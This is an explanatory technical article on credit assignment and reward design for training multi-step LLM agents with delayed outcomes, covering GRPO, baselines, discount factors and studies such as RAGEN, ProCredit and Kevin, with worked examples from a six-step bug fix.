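# Credit assignment and reward design for multi-step LLM agents with delayed outcomes

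## Why is it hard to reward an agent whose result comes late?

Credit assignment means working out how much each action in a series contributed to the result. It matters in training LLM agents, which are large language models with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent acts, reads what comes back and acts again, and it may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether the job succeeded. Training then has to use that one late result to decide whether to make each action more or less likely in future.

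A *step* is one model response, usually with a tool call, plus the environment's reply (a "turn" in many papers). The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, programs, web pages and sometimes a human user. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, also called a "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode". An *outcome reward* is a score for the result of the run, given once, at the end.

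Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to fix bugs in real Python projects. Their agent starts from a bug report, searches and edits files, runs shell commands, and ends the run with a submit command. The reward is 1 if the final patch passes a suite of tests and 0 otherwise, and earlier steps earn nothing. Very long runs also incur a penalty. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the model's success rate rose from 11% to 20% after fine-tuning on its own successful runs, and then to 39% with reinforcement learning. The team still lists credit assignment as a fundamental challenge. Their method spreads a single score over thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, which they expect to make updates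 noisy and inefficient.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement learning repeats three steps: the model attempts a task several times (ten times per problem in the bug-fixing work), a program or another model scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights based on the scores. The model is never shown a better solution. Training can only raise or lower the probability of things the model itself tried, so the result depends heavily on the scores.

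A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. An action is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the basic update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, which for an agent is the history of the run so far. The gradient term, which begins with $\nabla$, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. If the number $\Psi_t$ is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The larger its magnitude, the larger the change.

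The gradient determines which weights to change, but we still have to choose $\Psi_t$ for each step. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) call this the temporal problem and distinguish it from the structural problem of assigning credit to individual network parameters.

An obvious candidate for $\Psi_t$ is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the run:

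$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Rewards from before step $t$ are left out because an action at step $t$ cannot affect them.

With rewards of 0 and 1, training on the raw return pushes up the probability of every action in a successful run, even on a task that the model nearly always solves, and a failed run produces no update. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected return, which makes updates vary less from one batch of runs to the next. As Lambert explains, this leaves the average update the same, provided that the baseline does not depend on the action chosen. The probabilities of all the possible actions add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting the same amount from every action's return cancel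 out on average.

The *advantage* takes this idea to its limit:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a_t$, and $V$ is the expected return from the same situation when the model chooses as it usually does. A positive advantage means that the action did better than the model's average choice in that situation. For a real agent, $Q$ and $V$ can only be estimated. One approach is to train a *critic*, a model that predicts the return from a given point in a run. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no critic and scores each run against other runs of the same task.

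### A bug fixed in six steps

Suppose an agent takes six steps to fix a bug. It reads the wrong file, runs the tests, reads the right file, makes a wrong edit that fails the tests, makes a correct edit, and submits. The outcome reward is 1, but we can't tell from that reward alone which steps deserve credit.

Without discounting, the return from each of the six steps is 1. If the model solves this task in half of its attempts, subtracting a baseline of 0.5 gives every step a score of +0.5. Reading the wrong file then gets as much reinforcement as making the correct edit.

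In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that if three out of a hundred attempts at a maths problem reach the right answer, training reinforces every token of those three, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would review the work and sort the good parts from the bad. Karpathy's criticism is fair for any single run. Over many runs the errors partly cancel, because useless steps also appear in failed attempts, where training makes them less likely. This is presumably how the bug-fixing agent improved at all.

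A finer way to divide credit would be to track how the chance of success changes during the run. When the only reward is a final 1 or 0, that chance equals $V$. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Action | Environment's reply | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the wrong file | Code unrelated to the bug | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 2 | Run the tests | An error trace that names another file | 0.45 | 0.65 | +0.20 |
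| 3 | Read the right file | The faulty function | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 4 | Make a wrong edit | Tests fail, with a detailed message | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 5 | Make a correct edit | Tests pass | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| 6 | Submit | The final test suite passes | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The changes add up to 0.50, the amount by which this run beat the model's average. The step with the wrong file lowered the total slightly. Running the tests didn't change the program, but it helped the most because the trace pointed to the right file.

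The failed edit is harder to judge. Taken alone it is a mistake. But suppose the failure message shows that the function sometimes receives an empty list, a case the agent had not considered. The chance of a fix then goes up, from 0.70 to 0.80. Had the message been a bare "test failed", with a half-broken file to clean up, the chance might have dropped to 0.60 instead. The failed edit would then score −0.10 and the correct edit after it +0.35. The outcome reward is 1 in both versions and gives no way to tell them apart. (A correct edit at step 4 would have been better than either.)

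The extra 0.05 in the last row comes from the final tests turning out well. By step 6, submitting was the only sensible thing left to do, so its true advantage is close to zero. When a model is only writing text, the action fully determines the next situation, which is the old text plus one more token, and Lambert notes that the change in $V$, plus any reward, then equals the advantage. In an agent's environment, the same action can lead to different results, so the change also reflects luck, which takes many runs to average out.

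Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit assignment as learning the influence of an action over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They illustrate it with a small maze in which the agent chooses between two actions at every point, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. The later actions on the winning path also come before the reward but have no influence on it. They also acknowledge that credit is still poorly defined mathematically, and most work uses expected return in its place.

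### An old problem

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961 when discussing machines that play games such as chess or checkers, or that write computer programs. A win or loss in a game results from a vast number of decisions, and Minsky asked how a machine could divide the credit among them. He thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were nearly independent, and that a machine limited to such cases would be a weak problem-solver.

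Minsky's example of failure resembles a coding agent. A learning system built by a researcher named Friedberg generated random programs of 64 instructions and, whenever a program worked, reinforced the individual instructions in it. The system learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to credit assignment. He argued that instructions work in groups, so reinforcing them one by one was unlikely to succeed.

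Allen Newell, another founder of the field, raised this worry before the credit assignment problem had its name. Minsky quoted him as doubting that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn from in any reasonable time. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) quantifies a similar doubt. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per run, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, it carries just under half a bit. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, provides about three bits per token for most of its length. A long agent task may take a million tokens of output, and its reward provides at most one bit for all of them.

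If each step in the six-step run either helped or did not, there are 64 possible patterns, and a single bit cannot identify which one occurred. The error message at step 4 holds far more information about what went wrong than that bit does. But when training uses only outcomes, the message affects what the agent does next and does not count toward the score.

These figures are upper limits, as the Oxford essay acknowledges. A model may not absorb everything that pre-training offers, and knowing whether a task succeeded is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty web comment. Scoring partial success would also raise the limit for task results. The argument makes it plausible that learning from late results is inefficient, but it doesn't establish how inefficient.

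### What agents add

Agent runs have become long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models that covers work up to July 2026, gives rough ranges for run length on several common benchmarks. The first row, a set of school maths problems, is for comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | Steps per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answer a school maths problem | 1 | 200–800 |
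| ALFWorld, WebShop | Do household chores in a text game; shop on a simulated website | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena | Carry out tasks on working copies of websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench | Fix bugs in real software | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In *SWE-Master* (2026), which reports on the training of software agents, most solved runs took between 20 and 60 steps, consistent with the SWE-bench row. Success rates fell as runs grew longer, but this may be partly because harder bugs take more steps. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a coding benchmark in which a user inspects the work and sends corrections, one of the longest runs took over 1,000 agent steps and 27 user messages.

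An agent's run is hard to reward partly because it is long, but Zhang points out that its actions also differ in kind. Choosing the wrong tool can make the whole attempt fail, while a clumsy output format hardly matters, and the few decisive choices can often be identified only afterward. Intermediate progress is harder to check than in a mathematical derivation. A reader can often verify one line of a derivation, but the worth of a web search depends on what it returns. The agent also sees only part of its environment, such as the files it has opened or the results of the queries it has run.

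Because of that partial view, a step that looks bad in hindsight may not deserve blame. Zhang separates three cases:

- **Decision error.** The agent had enough information and chose poorly. Reading the wrong file at step 1 is an error of this sort if the bug report named the right one.
- **Exploration.** The agent was right to gather information, even though the immediate result was negative. If the report gave no clue and the wrong file was the likeliest place to look, step 1 belongs here. So does the failed edit at step 4, if it was a cheap way to test a guess.
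- **Information gap.** The agent lacked a crucial fact, and no available action could have supplied it. Nothing in the six-step run fits, but Golubev and colleagues met real instances when they chose their training tasks. Some tests could pass only if the agent guessed the particular names that the tests expected, and the team removed those tasks.

Training should respond differently to each. A decision error should become less likely, while a sensible exploratory step should survive even when it finds nothing. An unavoidable failure provides no information about the quality of the agent's choices. Zhang finds that most current methods do not explicitly address this distinction and instead assign credit by outcome. *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) still describes converting run-level outcomes into reliable credit for single actions as a central challenge, especially for decisions made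 far from the end of the run.

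## What happens when every action gets the same final score?

GRPO is a popular way to train on outcome rewards, and it makes no attempt to tell good steps from bad ones. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each run with the others in its group, all attempts at the same task, and gives it one advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

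$R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, $G$ is the number of runs in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Every token of a response gets the same advantage (*Token Hidden Reward*, 2025). For an agent, the response is everything the model wrote from the first step to the last. DeepSeek also defined a version that uses step scores (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025), but the basic version needs only the final result.

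Suppose an agent tries to fix the bug from the six-step example four times and succeeds twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives every token of a successful run +0.5 and every token of a failed run −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, changes these values to +1 and −1.

| Run | Steps | Reward | Score for every step, before division |
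|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the wrong file, run the tests, read the right file, make a wrong edit, make a correct edit, submit | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | Run the tests, read the right file, make a correct edit, submit | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | Run the tests, read the right file, make a wrong edit, submit | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | Read the wrong file, make a wrong edit, submit | 0 | −0.5 |

The wrong edit in run A gets the same reinforcement as the correct edit that follows it. In run C, running the tests and finding the faulty function were good steps, but both score −0.5. The problem gets worse as runs grow longer. As Zhang notes, a wrong tool call at the third step gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

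Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare results more weight. With one success in eight runs, the success gets a normalized score of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. A single lucky run can therefore change the model a lot and reinforce any odd steps it contained. Lambert discusses this bias for questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

### Groups without a learning signal

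If all four runs fail (score 0) or all four succeed (score 1), every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no information about which actions to prefer.

If $G$ independent attempts at a task each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With ten runs per problem, as in the bug-fixing work of Golubev and colleagues, a task with a 10% success rate produces no signal about 35% of the time, and a task with a 1% success rate about 90% of the time. The hardest tasks therefore use a lot of computing time but rarely affect training. Penalties can restore score differences between failed runs, but the model then learns from whatever the penalties measure.

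### Why training can still work

Adding up each action's scores across the four runs in the table credits the actions more sensibly than any single run does. The correct edit totals +1.0. Running the tests and reading the right file each total +0.5, reading the wrong file totals 0, and the wrong edit totals −0.5. Submitting also totals 0, because every run ends with it. Four runs will not usually give totals this neat, but the totals become more reliable with more runs.

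In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, half contain a wrong edit. Runs with the wrong edit succeed 40% of the time, and the others succeed 60% of the time. The wrong edit therefore appears in 20 successes and 30 failures. If every action scores +0.5 in a successful run and −0.5 in a failed one, the wrong edit's scores add up to 20 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5 = −5.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, prove a general version. If the model takes a flawed action with probability $q$, and the action adds $r$ to the chance of failure, its expected contribution before division is

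$$-qr(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, this is −0.05 per run, or −5 over 100 runs. The result is negative for any action that adds risk, unless the model takes the action every time, because then there are no runs without it for comparison.

The group mean is an average over the whole task, so a poor choice late in a promising run can still score above it. Suppose that agents succeed 70% of the time once they have found the faulty function. Half of them then make a wrong edit, which lowers the chance to 60%, and half make a correct one, which raises it to 80%. If the group mean is 0.5, the wrong edit averages +0.1. Its probability should still fall, because the correct edit averages +0.3 and making one edit more likely makes the other less likely. But this only helps if the model makes the correct edit often enough for training to reinforce it.

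### Do wrongly rewarded steps explain why agents fail?

Agents trained with GRPO often repeat actions that achieve nothing. Liu and colleagues dispute a common explanation, reward miscalibration, which holds that the model learns to repeat itself because GRPO gives positive scores to useless repeats in successful runs. They found that repeated actions were more common in failed runs than in successful ones, so the average score for a repeat should have been negative. Yet the model did not become less confident in repeating itself during training, and the share of repeats that it made in five of ten trials rose.

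One proposed explanation is gradient coupling, in which an update meant for one step also changes the model's behavior at another. This can happen because an agent's input at each step is nearly the same as the previous one, with one new observation added, and because the agent often chooses from a small set of actions. For example, if opening a drawer was right in one situation, reinforcing it there may also make the model more likely to open a drawer where that is useless.

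To test this, the team collected runs in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and selected pairs of steps. For each pair, they made a single training update on one step and measured how much the other's probability changed. The shift was noticeable, and largest when both steps had the same action but different inputs. Samples from ALFWorld also resembled each other far more than samples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

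The formula above suggests that this spillover matters most when the flawed action is already common. The correction $qr(1-q)$ is largest at $q = 0.5$ and shrinks as $q$ rises further, so Liu and colleagues call the range above 0.5 a "danger zone". Suppose again that $r = 0.2$, and that updates on similar steps push the flawed action up by a constant 0.03. The correction is stronger than this push only when $q$ is between about 0.18 and 0.82. If $q$ starts below 0.18, it rises to that level, where the push and the correction balance. If it starts above 0.82, it keeps growing. This is one reason to start from a model that seldom makes the mistake, such as one fine-tuned on good examples.

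To remedy this, the team also trained the agent to classify actions as good or bad, so that its internal representations of the two would move apart. The table shows mean success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that adds scores for individual steps.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
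|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.8% | 49.0% |
| GRPO with classification | 86.5% | 54.5% |
| GiGPO | 87.0% | 53.4% |
| GiGPO with classification | 90.1% | 57.8% |

With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, classification raised GRPO's results from 89.7% to 92.0% in ALFWorld and from 57.7% to 63.5% in ScienceWorld.

The one-update test is good evidence that coupling exists. The success rates are weaker evidence that coupling matters more than credit assignment, because GiGPO's step scores alone helped about as much as classification did. The classification task also adds new information about single steps, since some of its labels came from another model, DeepSeek V3. The proof concerns averages, and in a group of eight or sixteen runs, a useless step can easily appear in more successes than failures. Correcting that takes further runs.

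### The echo trap

Training on whole-run scores can also collapse after a promising start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied this in four environments. One was WebShop, the simulated shopping site, and the other three were simple games:

| Game | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose between two options with symbolic names, such as "Dragon" and "Phoenix" | The safe option always pays 0.15; the risky one pays 1 a quarter of the time |
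| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target without getting it stuck | +10 for finishing, +1 for a box on target, −1 for a box off target, −0.1 per action |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a slippery grid where only a third of moves go as intended | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |

The team used Qwen2.5-0.5B for the games and the 3B version for WebShop. Each batch had 8 starting situations, with 16 runs of up to five steps from each. They compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic to estimate an advantage for each token. For GRPO, they added up the rewards in each run and gave every token in it the same normalised total, even in Sokoban, where the environment scores each action.

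PPO and GRPO both improved at first in Bandit and Sokoban and then collapsed, GRPO sooner than PPO. GRPO was more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake, perhaps because the random slips make returns hard for PPO's critic to predict. Both methods did well on WebShop, where the model started with a high success rate.

Before training, the Bandit model gave varied reasons for preferring one option. By iteration 150, its answers were nearly identical statements that it would choose Dragon, with no reasons given. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap", in which the model trains on its own output, reinforces a few phrases that earned reward, and stops exploring alternatives.

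The spread of rewards within groups often shrank before performance fell. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at iteration 40, and the average reward collapsed at iteration 90. On Bandit, the spread was lowest around iteration 70, the reward peaked at 120, and the size of the updates spiked at 170. Recovery was unlikely after such a spike.

Equal credit cannot be the whole cause of the collapse, because PPO also collapsed even though it gives different tokens different advantages. Training does not always collapse when a whole run shares one score. Golubev and colleagues trained a far larger model that way, and it became much better at fixing bugs.

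The model's written reasoning also deteriorated. In Sokoban, its average length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 iterations. In one run, the model misdescribed where it had to push the box but still solved the puzzle, so its faulty reasoning earned a positive reward. Training the model without written reasoning made little difference on ordinary Sokoban puzzles (20.7% against 21.5%).

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from a search program reached 74.6% on Sokoban, so the task was learnable. Even a stabilised form of reinforcement learning reached only 20.3%. On Frozen Lake, fine-tuning's lead was small, at 23% against 21.8%.

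One remedy was to train only on starting situations where the results varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the 75% of situations with the most variation delayed collapse from iteration 100 to 140, and keeping only the top 50% prevented it during the experiment. This filtering helped GRPO less.

A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation. Training usually includes two terms besides the reward: a penalty for moving too far from the starting model and a bonus for varied output. Both apply the same way to every task. When rewards in a group barely differ, the advantages are close to zero and these two terms dominate the update. Such a group can therefore still change the model, but in a direction unrelated to the task.

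To check this, the team sorted tasks into six sets by reward variance. The part of the update that came from rewards grew with the variance, while the part from the other two terms stayed flat. They also trained four models, each on a different quarter of the tasks, and performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

The damage can be hard to see because the model may go on producing varied text that no longer depends on the task. *RAGEN-2* calls this "template collapse" and detects it by checking whether a piece of reasoning fits its own task better than the other tasks in the batch. A measure based on this check had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

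Dropping groups with low reward variance usually helped. With PPO and a 3B model, the best success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. With GRPO, it rose from 12.1% to 21.1% on Sokoban but fell from 70.9% to 67.9% on Frozen Lake. The method also stopped helping when at least 80% of the movement on Frozen Lake was random, because rewards then vary mostly by luck and a wide spread no longer indicates that some choices were better than others.

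### Is outcome feedback inherently weaker?

GRPO's problems could arise because it uses the final score crudely or because the score itself contains too little information. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) addresses this question by comparing how much data a learner needs with only a final score and with a score for every step.

They consider a fixed collection of runs, each labelled only with its total reward, and assume that this total is the sum of hidden rewards for single steps. The learner has a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the function whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals, and can then use any method designed for step feedback. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating the expected total reward of a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) is at most about

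$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of runs and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate functions. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data takes it.

This result is surprising because mistakes in step rewards can cancel out. A learner might credit reading the right file with 0.2 too much and the correct edit with 0.2 too little, and every run containing both would still have the right total. But in other runs the agent reads the same file and then makes a different edit, and the mistake shows up in those totals. The proof relies on many runs passing through the same situation with different beginnings and endings.

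Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome feedback is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can be large. For the same error, their bound on the number of runs needed is a thousand times higher for 60-step runs than for 6-step runs, although this is an upper limit and a better method might need fewer.

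Coverage is a bigger obstacle for language models. If the situation includes the whole history, two runs that differ at the first step never reach the same situation later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions then amounts to coverage of entire runs. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a run, it is 64 times as likely to produce the whole run when the run has six steps, and more than $10^{18}$ times as likely when it has sixty.

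Their guarantee also applies only to data that someone has already collected. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses what to try next. They give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after roughly

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}} H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, leaving out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the candidate functions. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small when a single set of data could cover everything that the policies under consideration might do. The proof assumes that the candidates include good approximations of the true rewards and values, and that a further set of functions can represent the value estimates that the algorithm computes along the way. Under these conditions, the bound is only about $H$ times larger than the one for a comparable method with step rewards.

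Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcome feedback can take far more runs than learning from a reward after each step. Their examples have only two steps, and the learner already knows how actions lead from one situation to the next. The rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough when the learner sees a reward after each step, but the number of runs must grow exponentially with $d$ when it sees only the total. Adding the rewards together removes information that they contain separately, so the learner must search for a small target with almost no sign of whether it is getting closer.

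The two findings are compatible because they use different measures of difficulty. Final scores are nearly as useful as step rewards when a modest amount of data can cover the possible situations. But if a problem is easy only because its step rewards have a simple structure, adding them up can hide that structure. Neither guarantee applies to GRPO, which gives the whole run one score without estimating rewards for single steps.

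## How much should a later outcome count for an earlier action?

GRPO gives the first step of a run the same credit as the last. A simple alternative is to make the outcome count less for earlier actions. The discounted return does this by multiplying a reward by the discount factor γ once for each step of delay.

In the six-step run, the only reward is the 1 at the end. With γ = 0.9, submitting has a return of 1, and the correct edit before it has a return of 0.9. The return shrinks by the same factor with each earlier step, so the first step, reading the wrong file, gets $0.9^5$, or 0.59. The same discount reduces the first step's return far more in a fifty-step run. The table gives the return of the first step in a successful run.

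| Steps in the run | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

### Steps or tokens

The effect of a discount factor γ depends on the unit of delay. Many training programs treat each token as a separate action. With γ = 0.999 per token, a delay of 5,000 tokens leaves about 0.007 of the reward, and a bug-fixing run can easily reach 100,000 tokens. If each step has 500 tokens, a discount factor of 0.99 per step is equivalent to about 0.99998 per token.

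Whether the discount applies per token or per step also determines which behavior it discourages. At 0.999 per token, a step with 2,000 tokens of reasoning cuts the credit of everything before it to 14%, while a 20-token command cuts it to 98%. A per-step discount reduces earlier credit by the same factor in both cases, so it discourages extra tool calls but not longer reasoning within a step.

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a collection of training environments for agents, describes a third choice, which is to treat the whole run as one action. People who train agents with GRPO usually do this. With only one action, there are no later steps to discount, so γ is effectively fixed at 1.

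### Noise, short runs and early decisions

Discounting can reduce noise. When rewards arrive throughout a run, the return from an early step includes the random variation in every later reward. If 50 rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of their sum is 50 times that of a single reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the variance is only about five times that of a single reward. But discounting also reduces the weight given to an action's real long-term effects.

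This benefit largely disappears when the only reward comes at the end. Discounting then shrinks the difference between a good and a bad first step by the same factor as the noise, so the difference is no easier to detect.

Discounting also favours short runs. In the group of four attempts at the bug, run A succeeded in six steps and run B in four. At γ = 0.9, running the tests earns 0.66 in run A and 0.73 in run B, because run B reached the reward sooner. That seems right here, since run A's extra steps were a wrong file and a wrong edit. But the discount would be the same if the extra steps had been careful checks before submitting.

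Finally, discounting gives early decisions too little credit. Running the tests raised the chance of success more than any other step, but it gets 0.66, while submitting, the only sensible step left by then, gets the full 1. Planning is discounted most because it usually comes first and its benefits take the longest to appear.

Some methods make early credit noisier still by subtracting a single average return, taken over all steps of all runs. If all four attempts had taken the same six steps and succeeded, the average discounted return would be 0.78, and the first three steps would receive negative credit. These shifts cancel out over many runs, as they do with other baselines, but a single batch may make good opening steps less likely.

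### When is a shorter run better?

Nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), and few researchers have tried other values. An agent's run always ends, so it doesn't need the discount that keeps the return finite in a task that never ends. *EPO* (2025), a method for training agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, is typical in using γ = 1 and a single reward for the outcome.

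With γ = 1, an agent gains nothing by finishing early. Liu and colleagues showed the effect of changing γ in a guessing game from *GEM*, where the agent must find a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with several values of γ. Lower values led to fewer guesses, and the agent learned binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Trainers who keep γ at 1 can get a similar effect by limiting the number of steps or subtracting a small penalty from the reward for each step.

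Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) uses a discount for the same purpose in a commercial research agent, which takes 23 reasoning steps on average and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. If the final answer is correct, step $i$ of a run with $T$ steps receives

$$r \times \gamma^{T-i}$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward. In a 23-step run, the first step would keep 80% of the reward at γ = 0.99 and 32% at γ = 0.95. Moonshot AI published neither its value of γ nor a comparison without the decay. The decay applies only to correct runs, which makes sense if failures carry a negative reward, because discounting would make a long failure less costly than a short one.

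The agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. This result doesn't show whether the decay helped. In an early experiment, Moonshot AI found that letting the agent discard unneeded documents made it take 30% more steps and perform better, so shorter runs were not always better, even for this agent.

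The clearest test of γ so far favours no discount. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks across simulated apps. Their method rewards each step for any increase in the share of acceptance checks that pass, and adds 1 for full success. They trained each version three times and tested it on 168 new tasks.

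| Model size | Success at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a "length tax". Adding a step that changes nothing delays every later reward by one step, so each earlier step loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the discounted reward still to come. At γ = 0.95, that is 5% per extra step, whatever the step was for. The shortest run had the highest average credit in 92–94% of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When the team recalculated credit for the same runs with γ = 1, the share fell to 5–16%.

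The agents did learn to take fewer steps. The team sorted the test tasks by how often models trained with GRPO solved them, which gave these results for the 9B model:

| Difficulty | Average steps, γ = 1 | Average steps, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

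On hard tasks, the discounted agent took seven fewer steps and succeeded half as often. Some of the steps it dropped were probably necessary.

Discounting only in groups where every attempt succeeds still hurt the larger models, even though it only favors short successes over long ones. The 9B and 35B models each scored more than four points below their undiscounted versions, while the 4B model lost nothing. Brevity learned on easy tasks apparently carries over to harder ones.

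Some of the damage from discounting may be specific to this method. It adds a comparison of whole runs to the credit for single steps, and only the step credit uses the discount, so the two favour different behaviour when γ is below 1. But GiGPO, which uses discounted returns to compare steps, also did better without discounting at 9B and 35B. Discounting makes sense when most extra steps are wasted, like unnecessary guesses in the guessing game, but in AppWorld an extra query may reveal what the agent needs to know.

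### Crediting a draft for later improvements

A much lower γ can work when every step has its own score. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The model writes a kernel, gets feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs, then revises it. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scores 0.

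The team first considered two simpler schemes. The first gave each version only its own score, which is the same as setting γ to 0. Some researchers favour this as a safety measure, but here it failed to reward rough drafts that led to fast kernels. The second gave every version the best score in the run, which ignored what each had contributed. The final method credits each version with its own score plus the discounted scores of later versions. The team also tried using the largest of these values instead of the sum.

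Suppose the first version fails, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third runs at twice the standard speed.

| Version | Own score | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Sum, γ = 0.8 | Largest, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.69 | 2.11 | 1.47 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1.72 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Third | 2.3 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

When rewards are discounted sums of scores with γ = 0.8, the slow second version gets a higher reward than the fast third, because its reward includes most of the third's score as well as its own. With γ = 0.4, the third version gets the higher reward, and the failed draft still gets some credit for the versions that followed.

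In the experiments, the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight versions, although its first attempts were weaker. Taking the largest value with γ = 0.8 did better when the model had fewer versions. Baronio and colleagues compared only these two values of γ, so we can't tell how an undiscounted sum would have done. Kevin's γ of 0.4 also can't simply be reused for a task with one reward at the end, because in the six-step run it would leave the first step with a credit of only 0.01.

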